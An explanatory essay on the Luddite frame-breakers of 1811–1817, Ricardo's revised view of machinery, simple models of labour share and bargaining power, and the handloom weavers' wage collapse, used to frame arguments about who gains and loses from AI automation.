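# The Luddites and AI: what the comparison says about skilled work, bargaining power and who gains from automation

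## The Luddites, their machines and the arguments drawn from them

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the Midlands and the North between March 1811 and April 1817, doing most of the damage in the first fourteen months. They acted in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who almost certainly never existed. Most were skilled, and their employers had begun to use machines to cut piece rates, hire people with less training or, in one trade, replace skilled workers altogether. Their name now comes up often in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some people use it to mock those who worry about their jobs, while others who want to know who will profit adopt it for themselves.

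The name "Luddite" covers three movements in three industries. They attacked different machines and wanted different things from the owners, so a comparison with AI depends a good deal on which movement the writer means.

### Knitting frames in the Midlands

The first Luddites were framework knitters, or stockingers, who made stockings and lace on hand-operated frames in and around Nottinghamshire. Merchants known as hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece. Few knitters owned their frames. According to Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, most rented one by the week and owed the rent even if they had produced nothing. Some frame owners were hosiers, but others had no connection with the trade and had bought frames during the boom after 1802 to rent them out. This drew more people into knitting shortly before demand for hosiery fell.

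The machine in dispute was the wide frame. An ordinary frame produced a stocking in one shaped piece, which the trade called "full-fashioned". A wide frame had more needles and produced a broad flat sheet, from which workers cut stocking shapes and stitched them up the back. These "cut-ups" took less time and skill to make, and hosiers paid less for them. Hosiers could also give the work to women, apprentices and "colts", who were workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. The wide frame was already decades old, dating from 1776 according to the hosiery-history site Knitting Together. Knitters had long made pantaloons on it without complaint, but they objected when hosiers began using it for stockings.

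The frame-breakers demanded full-fashioned work at the prices that 139 hosiers had agreed in 1805, lower frame rents, an end to colts, and wages in money instead of goods. They also thought the law supported them, because a charter from Charles II allowed the destruction of frames that made deceitful articles. The *Nottingham Review*, a local newspaper, explained in December 1811 that they attacked frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the frames made worthless goods. When they raided a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811, they smashed every wide frame and, as Griffin points out in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, left the standard ones alone. Within weeks they were also breaking some ordinary frames, where the owner paid below the agreed price or had put a woman to work.

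Some knitters were worse off than others. In *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, Roberts (2017) estimates that about two-thirds of them worked in the coarser branches of the trade, where a worker earned little more than a third of what a well-placed knitter could make in good times. He counts 123 episodes of frame-breaking in the county, only 16 of them in Nottingham itself. The rest happened in villages and small towns, where knitters tended to be poorer and less organised.

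### Shearing frames in Yorkshire

In the woollen districts around Huddersfield and Leeds, the Luddites were mostly croppers, who finished woven cloth by cutting its raised, fuzzy surface (the nap) level with hand shears. The shears weighed forty or fifty pounds, according to *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004). Two machines threatened the trade. The gig mill, which a Tudor statute had banned, raised the nap. The shearing frame cut it less well than a good cropper did, but its operator needed far less skill or experience.

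Large manufacturers such as William Cartwright at Rawfolds and William Horsfall at Marsden chose to install shearing frames. Small master dressers, who ran finishing workshops, bought them reluctantly because hand finishing had become too expensive to compete. The croppers wanted both kinds of owner to take the frames down. One letter warned a Mr Smith, near Holmfirth, that if he didn't do so by the end of the following week, at least 300 men would come to destroy his frames, and would also burn his buildings because he had put the men to the trouble of the journey.

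The Nottingham knitters could have gone on working every frame in the county if they were paid enough, but no rate of pay would have satisfied the Yorkshire croppers, because the shearing frame removed the need for their trade. The popular defence of the Luddites, that they objected only to how employers used machines, is therefore weaker in Yorkshire. Randall describes the conflict there as much more directly one of man against machine.

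Yorkshire workers did not oppose machinery in general. After some resistance in the 1780s, they had accepted scribbling engines, which prepared wool for spinning. Griffin argues that journeymen in Yorkshire workshops did scribbling as one job among several, so the engine took over only part of their work. In the West Country, the specialist men who did only scribbling fought the engine for longer.

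### Power looms in Lancashire and Cheshire

The third movement was among cotton handloom weavers, who mostly worked at home for piece rates. They opposed the power loom, a steam-driven machine housed in a factory. Inventors had worked on it since the 1780s, but it could weave coarse calico, a plain cotton cloth, at a profit only by 1811. The larger manufacturers owned the looms. The weavers first tried to negotiate limits on the looms' use. When that failed, they demanded that the owners remove the looms and the dressing machines that strengthened thread for power weaving.

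Lancashire is the hardest of the three regions to interpret, because the attacks there were mixed up with food riots and radical politics. Seven rioters died in the fighting with troops after an attack on a mill at Middleton, but only two were cotton workers; the others were two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. Binfield has also found documents that show Luddites acting for the spinners. An EBSCO reference article suggests that crowds picked power-loom factories mainly because they were the largest establishments in the area.

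That seems doubtful as a general account, since at least one person chose targets by the type of machine. In April 1812 someone signing himself "General Justice" wrote to Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer. The writer said his men had not burned the factory because other, industrious masters occupied parts of it, but that they meant to destroy the dressing machines and steam looms, whoever owned them.

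### War, trade and the price of bread

The trouble came after changes in trade and food, and the machines do not explain its timing. Wide frames were already thirty-five years old in 1811, and Roberts notes that none of the knitters' complaints was new that year. From 1807 Britain tried to blockade the European ports under Napoleon's control through decrees known as the Orders in Council. These provoked the United States into closing its ports to British ships in 1809, and Yorkshire woollens and Lancashire cottons both lost an important market. By April 1812 Yorkshire merchants estimated that more than £1,000,000 worth of cloth lay unsold in their warehouses.

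The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor. Wheat cost 126 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in May 1812, double the average of the 1790s, according to Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*. Binfield doubts that machines were the main threat to textile workers. He thinks hunger and lost markets mattered at least as much, and that machines were the targets workers could reach.

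Workers had also been running out of lawful remedies. Cotton weavers had petitioned Parliament in great numbers, but Griffin calls the 1808 select committee on their grievances a sop. In 1809 Parliament repealed the old woollen statutes that the croppers had relied on to keep gig mills out. The framework knitters made the last attempt in the spring of 1812, when they gathered more than 10,000 signatures and asked for a law to regulate their trade. Their leader, Gravener Henson, wrote hopefully that they had only "Dr Smith's Disciples", the followers of Adam Smith, to contend with, but the House of Lords rejected the bill in July.

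### From Arnold to the York executions

Early in 1811 knitters at Arnold, a village four miles from Nottingham, entered workshops and took the jack-wires out of frames that were making cut-ups. This stopped the frames without doing lasting damage, and the knitters left the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham market place, a crowd gathered at Arnold and smashed fifty frames by Randall's count, or sixty-three according to Knitting Together. Knitters broke some two hundred more in the next three weeks. The hosiers then recommended a return to the old prices, and the summer was quiet.

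The truce failed in the autumn, as trade worsened and more hosiers turned to wide frames. Attacks resumed and spread into Derbyshire and Leicestershire. The government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham. The Home Secretary called this the largest force ever needed against a local disturbance. In February 1812 he introduced a bill to make frame-breaking a capital crime, where the maximum sentence had been fourteen years' transportation. Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords, but it became law by early March.

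By then the movement had reached Yorkshire. On 22 February about a hundred men with blackened faces broke shearing frames in workshops near Huddersfield. By early April most of the small dressers had lost their frames or dismantled them, which left the big mills as targets. A crowd of around 300 wrecked one at Horbury on 9 April. Two nights later Cartwright and a party of soldiers drove the Luddites away from Rawfolds with gunfire, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. On 28 April gunmen killed Horsfall as he rode home from Huddersfield market. During the same weeks crowds in Cheshire and Lancashire attacked power-loom mills at Stockport and Middleton, and on 24 April rioters burned down a factory at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

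The government now sent troops into all three regions. Randall cites an estimate of perhaps 35,000 soldiers and militia, and magistrates used spies, night arrests and probably torture. In January 1813 a court at York convicted George Mellor of Horsfall's murder, and the authorities hanged him and sixteen other men. Binfield attributes the end of the movement partly to repression, but also to the withdrawal of the Orders in Council, somewhat cheaper food, and some employers' concessions on wages and the use of machines.

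Frame-breaking recurred occasionally in the Midlands. In June 1816 sixteen men forced their way into John Heathcoat's lace factory at Loughborough and destroyed more than fifty frames. The firm had cut wages by a third, as Navickas recounts in *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising*. Knitting Together puts the number of stocking frames broken from 1811 to 1817 at about a thousand, most of them by the end of 1812.

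### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers were central only in Lancashire and Cheshire. The Nottingham Luddites were knitters, and power looms were not involved there. The croppers did not weave either. Popular accounts tend to merge these groups into hand weavers smashing power looms. *Get with the times* (2026), from the American public broadcaster NPR, puts power looms in Nottingham. *We should all be Luddites* (2025), an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the Luddites as smashing "industrial weaving machines".

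Lancashire saw a larger wave of loom-breaking later, but not in Ned Ludd's name. In April 1826, during a financial crisis, crowds in the east of the county broke about 1,000 power looms in three days. The Open University's *Alas Poor Weavers* dates the permanent collapse of the weavers' way of life in that district to the depression of 1825–27.

The mix-up matters because the weavers are the standard example of a collapse in skilled wages and the Luddites of resistance, so it is easy to assume that one group lived through both. A Nottingham knitter in 1811 was losing work to lower-paid workers using an old machine, while a weaver in 1826 was losing it to a steam-driven machine in somebody else's factory.

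### "Luddite" as insult and as badge

Ludd began as something of a joke. In a story that went round in 1811, he was an apprentice knitter who was told to "square his needles", meaning adjust his frame, and flattened it with a hammer instead. Griffin connects the name with a man who broke frames in Leicester in 1779, but Binfield told NPR that there is no evidence Ludd existed.

The dictionary meaning is now much broader. Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* (2022) defines a Luddite as someone opposed to change, especially technological change. Randall blames the Victorians and their pride in industry for that meaning. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has written a history of the rebellion, dates it earlier. He told NPR that prosecutors portrayed the Luddites as misguided vandals from the start, and that business interests soon found the label useful.

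David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, recently dismissed the fear that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day". The radical journalist William Cobbett made a similar case when he addressed the Luddites in 1816, arguing that the wages a machine saved would pay for labour elsewhere.

Merchant is among those who have reclaimed the word "Luddite". He told NPR that the real Luddites were against "technology being used to exploit people". Activists in New York held a "Summer of Ludd" without social media in 2026, and *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (Stening, 2026) mentions a group of young New Yorkers who call themselves the Luddite Club. A newsletter from NEPC (2026), an American education policy centre, reports on researchers who see parallels between the machines the Luddites resisted and the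 AI tools now entering schools. Of these sources, the Brookings essay comes closest to a programme for action. It urges journalists, academics, policymakers and educators to ask who decides what AI is for, who benefits and who loses out, and it calls for governments to regulate how employers and schools deploy AI as well as how companies build it.

This version is closer to the historical record than the insult is, but it still simplifies. The letters of 1812 are about the price of stockings and whether Mr Smith will take down his frames, and they contain little about technology and society. Students who give up their smartphones also have little in common with knitters who spent their working lives at a machine.

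### Three arguments about AI

There are three separate arguments behind the name-calling, about who gains from a machine, who loses bargaining power because of it, and whose gatekeeping matters. Gatekeeping here means control, for any reason, over who may do a kind of work or use a machine. The same people play different parts in each argument, and gatekeeping needs two table rows because both sides did it.

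| Argument | In 1811–12 | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Hosiers and mill owners, and buyers of cheap stockings, at the expense of skilled workers | AI developers, firms that use AI, and their customers, at the expense of skilled workers |
| Who loses bargaining power | The trained knitter, to a colt on a wide frame; the cropper, to the shearing frame | The trained professional, to a less trained person with AI, or to the AI |
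| Gatekeeping by the trade | Apprenticed knitters against colts | Licensed professions against unlicensed people and AI services |
| Gatekeeping by the machine's owner | Hosiers who rented out frames or took them back | AI companies that grant, price or refuse access |

The Luddites accused particular employers of profiting at their expense. A poster of November 1811 accused Charles Lacy, a Nottingham hosier, of making £15,000 from fraudulent lace while reducing 700 workers to poverty. Lacy's counterpart is harder to identify today, because a hosier often owned the frame and also gave out the work, whereas a firm that replaces its translators with AI usually rents the model from another company. The firm, the developer and the buyer of the translation then share the saving, and the translator may have a complaint against any of them.

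Merchant's argument is mainly about bargaining power, a worker's ability to get better terms because the employer would lose by refusing. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), presents AI at work as the latest round of an old struggle in which bosses use new technology as leverage to deskill workers. The wide frame fits this argument well, because a hosier who could hand one to a colt lost little by refusing a trained knitter his price. The shearing frame fits less well, because the machine itself was the substitute for the trained worker. Anyone who makes this argument about AI ought to say which case they mean, since the substitute in the first case is a person who gains work from the change.

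The gatekeeping reading is the most awkward of the three for admirers of the Luddites. The knitters wanted to keep "colts", workers who had not served a full apprenticeship, out of the trade, and some of the frames they broke were worked by women. On this reading, the Luddites resemble a modern profession defending its licence against members of the public who could now do some of the same work with AI.

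But the hosiers also controlled access to work, because they rented out the frames that knitters needed. When nervous hosiers tried to cart their frames back to Nottingham in November 1811, the villagers who had rented them lost all their work. With AI, the company that decides who may use its model and on what terms is in the hosier's position, and both professionals and their clients are like the knitters who rented. Having an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that others can run it themselves, would be something like owning a frame.

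## How a machine can raise output and lower wages

Anyone who uses the Luddites to warn about AI assumes that a machine can make a trade more productive and leave its workers worse off. William Cobbett denied this when he addressed the Luddites in 1816, and David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, denied it three years later in a Commons debate on Robert Owen's scheme for relieving the poor, which relied on digging the land with spades. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for 16 December 1819, Ricardo argued that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". Manufacturers might make too much cotton or cloth, he said, but they would put their time and capital into something else once it was no longer profitable.

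Seventeen months later Ricardo took this back in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. The chapter begins with his old reasoning, using the stocking trade as an example. If machinery let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people wanted only twice as many, some knitters would lose their jobs. But the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owner would use it to hire people to make something else. Workers would earn the same money wages, and goods would be cheaper.

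Ricardo still thought landlords and capitalists gained from machines in this way, but he now believed that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to workers.

### Ricardo's example

Ricardo traced his mistake to assuming that a country's gross and net produce rise together. The gross produce is everything the country makes in a year, and the net produce is what remains for landlords and capitalists after supporting the workers. An employer cares only about the net produce, but the demand for labour depends on the gross, so a machine can be worth installing even if it reduces the gross produce and, with it, the demand for labour.

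In his example, a capitalist has £20,000. He has put £7,000 into buildings and tools and uses the other £13,000 to pay wages. In an ordinary year his men produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 to spend, a 10 per cent profit on his capital.

The next year he has half the men build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of necessaries. Together with his buildings and tools, these come to £22,000, so after taking his usual £2,000 he still has £20,000. But only £5,500 of that is now in a form that can pay wages.

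| | Ordinary year | Building the machine | Using the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine at the start | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

From the third year the capitalist can employ only 42 per cent of the labour he employed before. With the machine's help, those men need to produce only £7,500 a year to cover their wages and his £2,000 profit. Ricardo asked why it should matter to the capitalist whether the gross income was £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000, as long as the net income held up.

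In Ricardo's example, the capitalist makes no more money with the machine than without it, so it isn't obvious why he would build one. Ricardo answered that goods become cheaper, so the same £2,000 buys more, and that the first person to use a machine makes large profits until others copy it. The example also makes the odd assumption that wages come out of a fixed stock the employer has set aside, which later economists called the wage fund. An employer who could borrow to build the machine would not have to cut the wage bill to pay for it.

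Output also falls in that example. Ricardo's short example about horses, near the end of the chapter, is more relevant here. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food for fifty of them could feed horses instead, and that the horses would give him a larger crop. Net and gross revenue can both rise, but fifty men are out of work unless the extra income is large enough to hire them as well. In a letter that June, Ricardo took the idea to its limit and described a world in which machines did all the work and nobody wanted labour.

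He did not conclude that the state should discourage machines. He thought inventions came gradually and mostly absorbed new savings instead of money already paying wages. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, and those savings would soon more than replace the money diverted from wages. He also thought a country that held machinery back would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of the country's own workers.

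### Why he changed his mind

One explanation is that John Barton persuaded him. In 1817 Barton had published a pamphlet on the condition of the labouring classes, and Marx quotes its main argument in *Theories of Surplus Value*. Barton held that the demand for labour depended on circulating capital, the part that supports workers, and not on fixed capital such as machines. As countries developed, fixed capital made up a growing share of the total. He reckoned that a piece of British muslin took at least a hundred times as much fixed capital as a similar piece of Indian muslin. In an extreme case, a nation might put a whole year's savings into fixed capital without increasing the demand for labour.

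Ricardo praised the pamphlet in his new chapter but rejected the extreme case. He thought that more capital would always bring some extra demand for labour, though proportionally less and less. Marx believed that Ricardo had adopted Barton's argument and gone beyond it in one important way. Barton had argued that machines slowed the growth of employment, and Ricardo saw that they could also put existing workers out of work.

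However, Ricardo had read Barton's argument in 1817 and rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, therefore think that events are more likely to have changed his view. From 1819 he sat on a Commons committee on the Poor Laws, which heard about workers who could not live on their wages. Handloom weavers, whose pay had collapsed, were also protesting angrily in these years. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind.

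The dates do not fit this second explanation well. The weavers' distress was already well known in December 1819. That August, cavalry had attacked a crowd at a reform meeting in Manchester, in the Peterloo Massacre. Members presented petitions from men wounded there, one of them a weaver, earlier in the sitting at which Ricardo defended machinery.

In Liberty Fund's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, Piero Sraffa dates Ricardo's change of mind to between late November 1820 and March 1821. During the autumn of 1820 Ricardo had been writing notes on a book by Thomas Malthus, who quoted Barton. In one note Ricardo accepted that it matters greatly to workers whether capital takes the form of machines. In another he asked whether the demand for labour would not fall greatly if horses did almost all of men's work. An acquaintance, Mallet, claimed in his diary that his own objection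 at one of Ricardo's dinners had started the rethinking, and that Ricardo had told him so. This evidence makes Barton's argument, which Ricardo met again through Malthus, the likelier source of the new theory, though the distress may well have made Ricardo readier to listen.

Ricardo's follower J. R. McCulloch was appalled. McCulloch had endorsed Barton in January 1820, but Ricardo had talked him out of it, and McCulloch had just defended machinery in print when the new edition reached him. Ricardo replied that his new conclusions were as demonstrable as geometry.

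*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) gives Ricardo's chapter a milder reading. In that reading, Ricardo considered the harmful case narrow and expected higher productivity to raise saving and eventually the demand for labour. The chapter supports the long-run claim. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that the harmful case is narrow, because Ricardo wrote that machinery "frequently must" reduce the gross produce and that workers were right to think it frequently harmed them.

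Economists later stopped using the wage fund. In 1901 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, whom Mokyr and colleagues quote, instead studied how a new technology affects the marginal product of labour, the output that one more worker adds. He found that the technology could raise or lower it. The modern account starts from this finding and separates three things that Ricardo's example does not distinguish: how much of the output goes to workers, how many workers a trade employs, and what a worker can get from a particular employer.

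### The share of output that goes to workers

The first part is a piece of arithmetic:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

If each worker produces £100 of output a week and the labour share is 0.60, the average wage is £60. If a machine reduces the labour share to 0.45, output per worker has to rise by a third, to £133, to keep the average wage at £60. If output per worker rose by only a fifth, to £120, the average wage would fall to £54, 10 per cent less than before.

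The share can fall because pay tends to follow marginal productivity, the amount one more worker adds, rather than average output. Employers hire as long as that amount at least covers what the worker costs. Suppose that ten croppers dress 100 pieces of cloth a week, and that an eleventh would add eight more. The owner then installs machines with which four people dress 120 pieces. Average output triples, from ten pieces per person to thirty. But the machines now do most of the work, and a fifth person might add only three pieces, which makes that person worth less to the owner than the eleventh cropper was.

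Average and marginal productivity need not rise together, and automation makes them diverge. Acemoglu and Johnson note that economists generally presume the two do rise together. In the Cobb–Douglas function, a common textbook formula for output, they are always in proportion, so wages keep pace with productivity and the labour share never changes.

Acemoglu and another economist, Pascual Restrepo, explain how this happens by treating production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. In their account, it matters a great deal whether a new machine takes over work that people were doing or improves on an older machine. In a simple version, there are 100 tasks, the firm spends the same amount on each, and people do 60 of them, so the labour share is 0.60. If machines take over 15 of those 60 tasks, the share falls to 0.45. If the machines doing the other 40 tasks improve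 instead, output rises and the share stays the same, so wages rise.

New tasks that only people can do raise labour's share of output again. If 20 such tasks appear, people perform 65 tasks out of 120, and the share recovers to 0.54. Output per worker then has to rise by only about 11 per cent, instead of by a third, to restore the old wage. Such work did eventually appear in the nineteenth century, for telegraph operators and trained engineers among others, but Acemoglu and Johnson think it was not widespread until after about 1850.

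The wage formula is true by definition, so a fall in labour's share of output doesn't prove that a machine caused it. Wages and output must also be measured in the same prices. A man who makes cloth and buys bread can produce more cloth and still get poorer if cloth gets cheaper relative to bread. The average wage also excludes people who have left the trade. In Ricardo's example, wages fall from 87 to 73 per cent of the gross produce, while output per remaining worker rises by 18 per cent. If the capitalist pays each remaining man as before, these two changes cancel out, so the average wage stays the same and the men he dismissed bear the whole loss.

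### Whether cheaper goods bring enough work

Whether a trade sheds workers depends on how much more it sells when its prices fall. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, then

new employment ÷ old employment = (new labour per unit ÷ old) × (new price ÷ old price)^(−e)

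Suppose a machine halves both the labour needed to make a stocking and its price. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their old level, and employment rises by about 41 per cent because each stocking needs half the labour. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by only 41 per cent and employment falls by about 29 per cent. If it is 1, sales double and employment stays the same. In Ricardo's stocking trade, output per worker quadruples and demand only doubles, which implies an elasticity of 0.5 if the price falls to a quarter.

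Joseph Hume made a similar argument against the knitters in May 1819, when the Commons considered a bill for their relief. According to Hansard's *Frame work knitters bill*, he said the bill would stop the manufacture of cheap hosiery and put more than 3,000 people out of work. Ricardo added only that he did not altogether agree with the bill's principle. Hume had a point about the number of jobs if buyers of cheap stockings would not have paid for better ones. But a hosier who sold more cut-ups could give the extra work to colts, so employment in the trade could grow while a trained knitter's pay fell.

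The calculation assumes that buyers get the whole saving. If the owner keeps part of it and cuts the price by only a quarter, sales rise by 54 per cent even with an elasticity of 1.5, and employment falls by 23 per cent. Elastic demand therefore protects jobs only to the extent that competition, or something else, forces the price down.

It also leaves out the effects on other trades, which can matter more. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by around 1795. Machines displaced some spinners, but the cheap yarn created work for weavers, and many former spinners took up the handloom. The power loom created no similar expansion of work in other trades, because factories had already mechanised much of the spinning. Cheaper cloth left consumers some money for other things, but clothing was a small part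 of their spending.

### When the employer has someone else to turn to

A machine can also lower pay without displacing anyone. Suppose a worker produces output worth p to an employer. The worker has an outside option worth b, such as another job, and the employer could make a profit of v by replacing the worker with a machine or a cheaper person. At a wage of w, the worker is better off by w − b than without a deal, and the employer by p − w − v. These gains add up to p − v − b, the surplus that the two have to divide. If the worker gets a fraction φ of it, the wage is

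w = b + φ(p − v − b)

With p = 100, b = 40 and φ = 0.5, v is 0 when the employer has no substitute for the worker. The surplus is then 60, and the worker gets 40 plus half of 60, which is 70. If a machine comes on the market that could replace the worker and bring the employer a profit of 40, v rises to 40, the surplus shrinks to 20 and the wage falls to 50. The employer's profit rises from 30 to 50. The employer does not have to buy the machine for this to happen, and the worker keeps the job and produces as much as before.

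If v rises to 60, the wage falls to 40, which is what the worker could get elsewhere. Above 60, no wage is acceptable to both, so the employer replaces the worker. The wide frame left most Nottingham knitters below this point, while the shearing frame pushed many Yorkshire croppers past it.

Only the gap between p and v matters here, so a machine that also helps the trained worker may do no harm. If it raises the worker's output from 100 to 140 and v from 0 to 40, the wage goes back to 70. Trained workers gain from a new tool when it adds more to their own output than to the profit an employer could make without them. A tool that helps beginners most can therefore fail to raise trained workers' wages, even though it makes everyone more productive.

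The formula assumes that there is a surplus to bargain over. Where many employers compete for workers who are all alike, a single employer can't push pay much below what others offer. The formula also assumes that both sides know the numbers. A machine that the employer could never get to work properly weakens the worker's position only if the worker believes it would work. Finally, the formula holds b and φ fixed, although machines can change them. If the same machine spreads through the whole trade, the other jobs a worker might have taken also get worse. If b falls from 40 to 20 while v stays at 40, the wage falls from 50 to 40.

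Law and organisation affect both φ and b. British workers at the time had no legal right to bargain collectively, which kept φ low. Acemoglu and Johnson cite reports that factory owners agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another employer in the area, which lowered b. New technology can also change φ, for instance by making it easier to monitor workers. When φ is low, even a machine that makes workers more productive and replaces nobody raises their pay only slightly. If φ is 0.2, b is 40 and no substitute is available, raising a worker's output from 100 to 120 lifts the wage from 52 to 56. The employer keeps the other 16 unless new firms enter the trade and compete it away.

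## What happened to the handloom weavers

*What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a May 2026 research brief from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, attributes the collapse in cotton handloom weavers' wages to the power loom, which it says spread through Britain between 1800 and 1820. But weavers had lost most of their pay by 1820, when power looms were still scarce, so the looms explain at most part of the collapse.

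### The boom in hand weaving

Cotton handloom weaving was a new trade, which Duncan Bythell dates from the 1770s to the late 1840s in *The labour force*, a chapter of his 1969 history *The Handloom Weavers*. Earlier spinners could rarely make cotton yarn strong enough for the warp, the lengthwise threads of a cloth, so Lancashire weavers crossed a linen warp with cotton. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, the water-frame, produced strong cotton warps, but all-cotton cloth was illegal in England until he obtained an Act of Parliament legalising it in 1774.

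Once machines were making cheap yarn, manufacturers needed people to weave it. G. H. Wood, a statistician who compiled figures for the industry in 1910, put the number of handloom weavers at 108,000 in 1788 and 164,000 in 1801. Some of the new weavers were former spinners, and many others had left farm work. The economic historian William Cunningham notes in *The Industrial Revolution* that farmers had to raise wages to find enough labourers.

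People remembered these years fondly. In *Wages*, another chapter of his book, Bythell quotes a Bolton manufacturer who said in 1834 that weaving had been "the trade of a gentleman", and that weavers had worn top boots and ruffled shirts when they brought in their work. An old Glasgow weaver recalled that families used to store enough meal, potatoes, cheese and butter at harvest to last until spring. Both men were speaking thirty years or more later, in a time of great distress, which may have made the earlier years seem better than they were.

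Historians disagree about when the good years were. Acemoglu and Johnson put them between about 1780 and 1800. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) puts them later. Allen estimates a good weaver's earnings by taking the price of a piece of cloth and subtracting the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's own costs and income. By this estimate, weavers earned about as much as building labourers in the late 1780s and early 1790s, pulled ahead in the late 1790s and stayed ahead for most of the next twenty years. Allen calls the difference a rent, meaning extra pay that weavers got only because there were too few of them.

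### The fall in pay

Wood's annual wage series, which Acemoglu and Johnson use, begins in 1806, when a handloom weaver earned 240 old pence (£1) a week, about twice as much as a cotton factory worker. The weaver's pay fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 by 1830, while factory pay stayed near 120.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | few |
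| 1813 | 212,000 | – | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 75d | – |
| 1833 | 213,000 | – | at least 100,000 |

The average for the whole industry, including factory workers, also fell by nearly half:

1806: (90,000 × 121 + 184,000 × 240) ÷ 274,000 = 201 pence

1820: (126,000 × 124 + 240,000 × 99) ÷ 366,000 = 108 pence

Acemoglu and Johnson give total employment in 1820 as 336,000 in their text, but the two groups add up to 366,000. Their average of 108 pence comes out only with the larger number, so the smaller one is probably a copying error. Weavers made up about two-thirds of the workforce in both 1806 and 1820, so the average did not fall because people moved from well-paid hand work into badly paid factories. With the 1806 proportions, the 1820 average would have been 107 pence.

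These are averages of very uneven earnings. Weavers worked by the piece, and piece rates varied with the cloth, the district and the time of year. Some weavers worked longer hours as rates fell, so their weekly pay fell less than their piece rates. Earnings could still drop abruptly. A family of six near Colne, in east Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 34 in 1815 and 25 in 1819.

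Food prices rose and fell during these years, but not by enough to make up for the weavers' lost income. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average of the four fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. The committee met because weavers had petitioned for help, so its witnesses had some reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that people with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

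### Whether the power loom caused it

A handloom weaver's weekly pay fell by 165 pence between 1806 and 1830. Most of that fall, 141 pence, had happened by 1820, when the country had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers.

A power loom could do more than one weaver's work, so the number of looms is not directly comparable with the number of weavers. Allen measures speed in picks, or passes of the shuttle across the cloth. Allowing for stoppages, a good hand weaver managed about 65 picks a minute and worked about 47½ hours a week. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks of Stockport patented in 1803, ran at only 35. Mechanics had raised the speed to about 65 by around 1820, and factories ran for twelve to fourteen hours a day. Assuming a six-day week, each loom would have done the work of one and a half to nearly two good weavers, and all the looms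 together would have done the work of 21,000 to 25,000, about a tenth of the number working by hand. This is a low estimate of the looms' share of the work, because many handloom weavers were women and children who did not weave full time. For 1813, the same calculation gives 2 per cent at most.

The looms are therefore hard to blame for the first part of the fall. Acemoglu and Johnson put the industry's average pay in 1815 at 150 pence, which implies that weavers were earning roughly 165 and had already lost about half of what they would lose by 1820. Cunningham similarly argues in *The Industrial Revolution* that machinery could not have caused the distress around 1813, because the power loom was still in its early stages.

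Power looms could have had more effect after 1813. The 11,750 that manufacturers added between then and 1820 did the work of perhaps 18,000 to 21,000 hand weavers, while the number of hand weavers grew by 28,000, so the new looms took about two-fifths of the growth in weaving. A machine can also depress pay before many people use it, if employers can credibly threaten to buy one or if its output sets the price others must match.

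How far it can do so depends on what the machine costs to run. Allen argues, contrary to the usual story, that high pay for weavers brought the power loom into use. Horrocks's loom was slower than a man and barely covered its costs. It was worth installing because women worked it for lower pay and longer hours, because a new dressing machine prepared the warp and let one weaver mind two looms, and because hand weaving had become so expensive. At the average prices of 1800–14, Allen calculates that the loom needed only 38 picks a minute to earn a 15 per cent return. If hand weavers had been earning no more than building labourers, it would have needed about 64, which he thinks manufacturers did not achieve until 1822.

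Allen supports this with the case of Ulster. Power looms built for cotton could weave linen with small changes, but Ulster's linen manufacturers still used hand weavers in the 1840s, when a weaver cost about a shilling a day. The manufacturers adopted power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had reduced the workforce and raised wages.

If Allen is right, the early power loom could erode the weavers' premium over labourers but could not push their pay far below a labourer's wage, because the loom would no longer have been profitable. But by 1820 weavers earned 99 pence a week, while farm labourers earned around 130 pence for a six-day week, based on daily wages of about 23 pence in the 1810s and slightly less in the 1820s. Something besides the power loom must therefore have been holding weavers' pay down.

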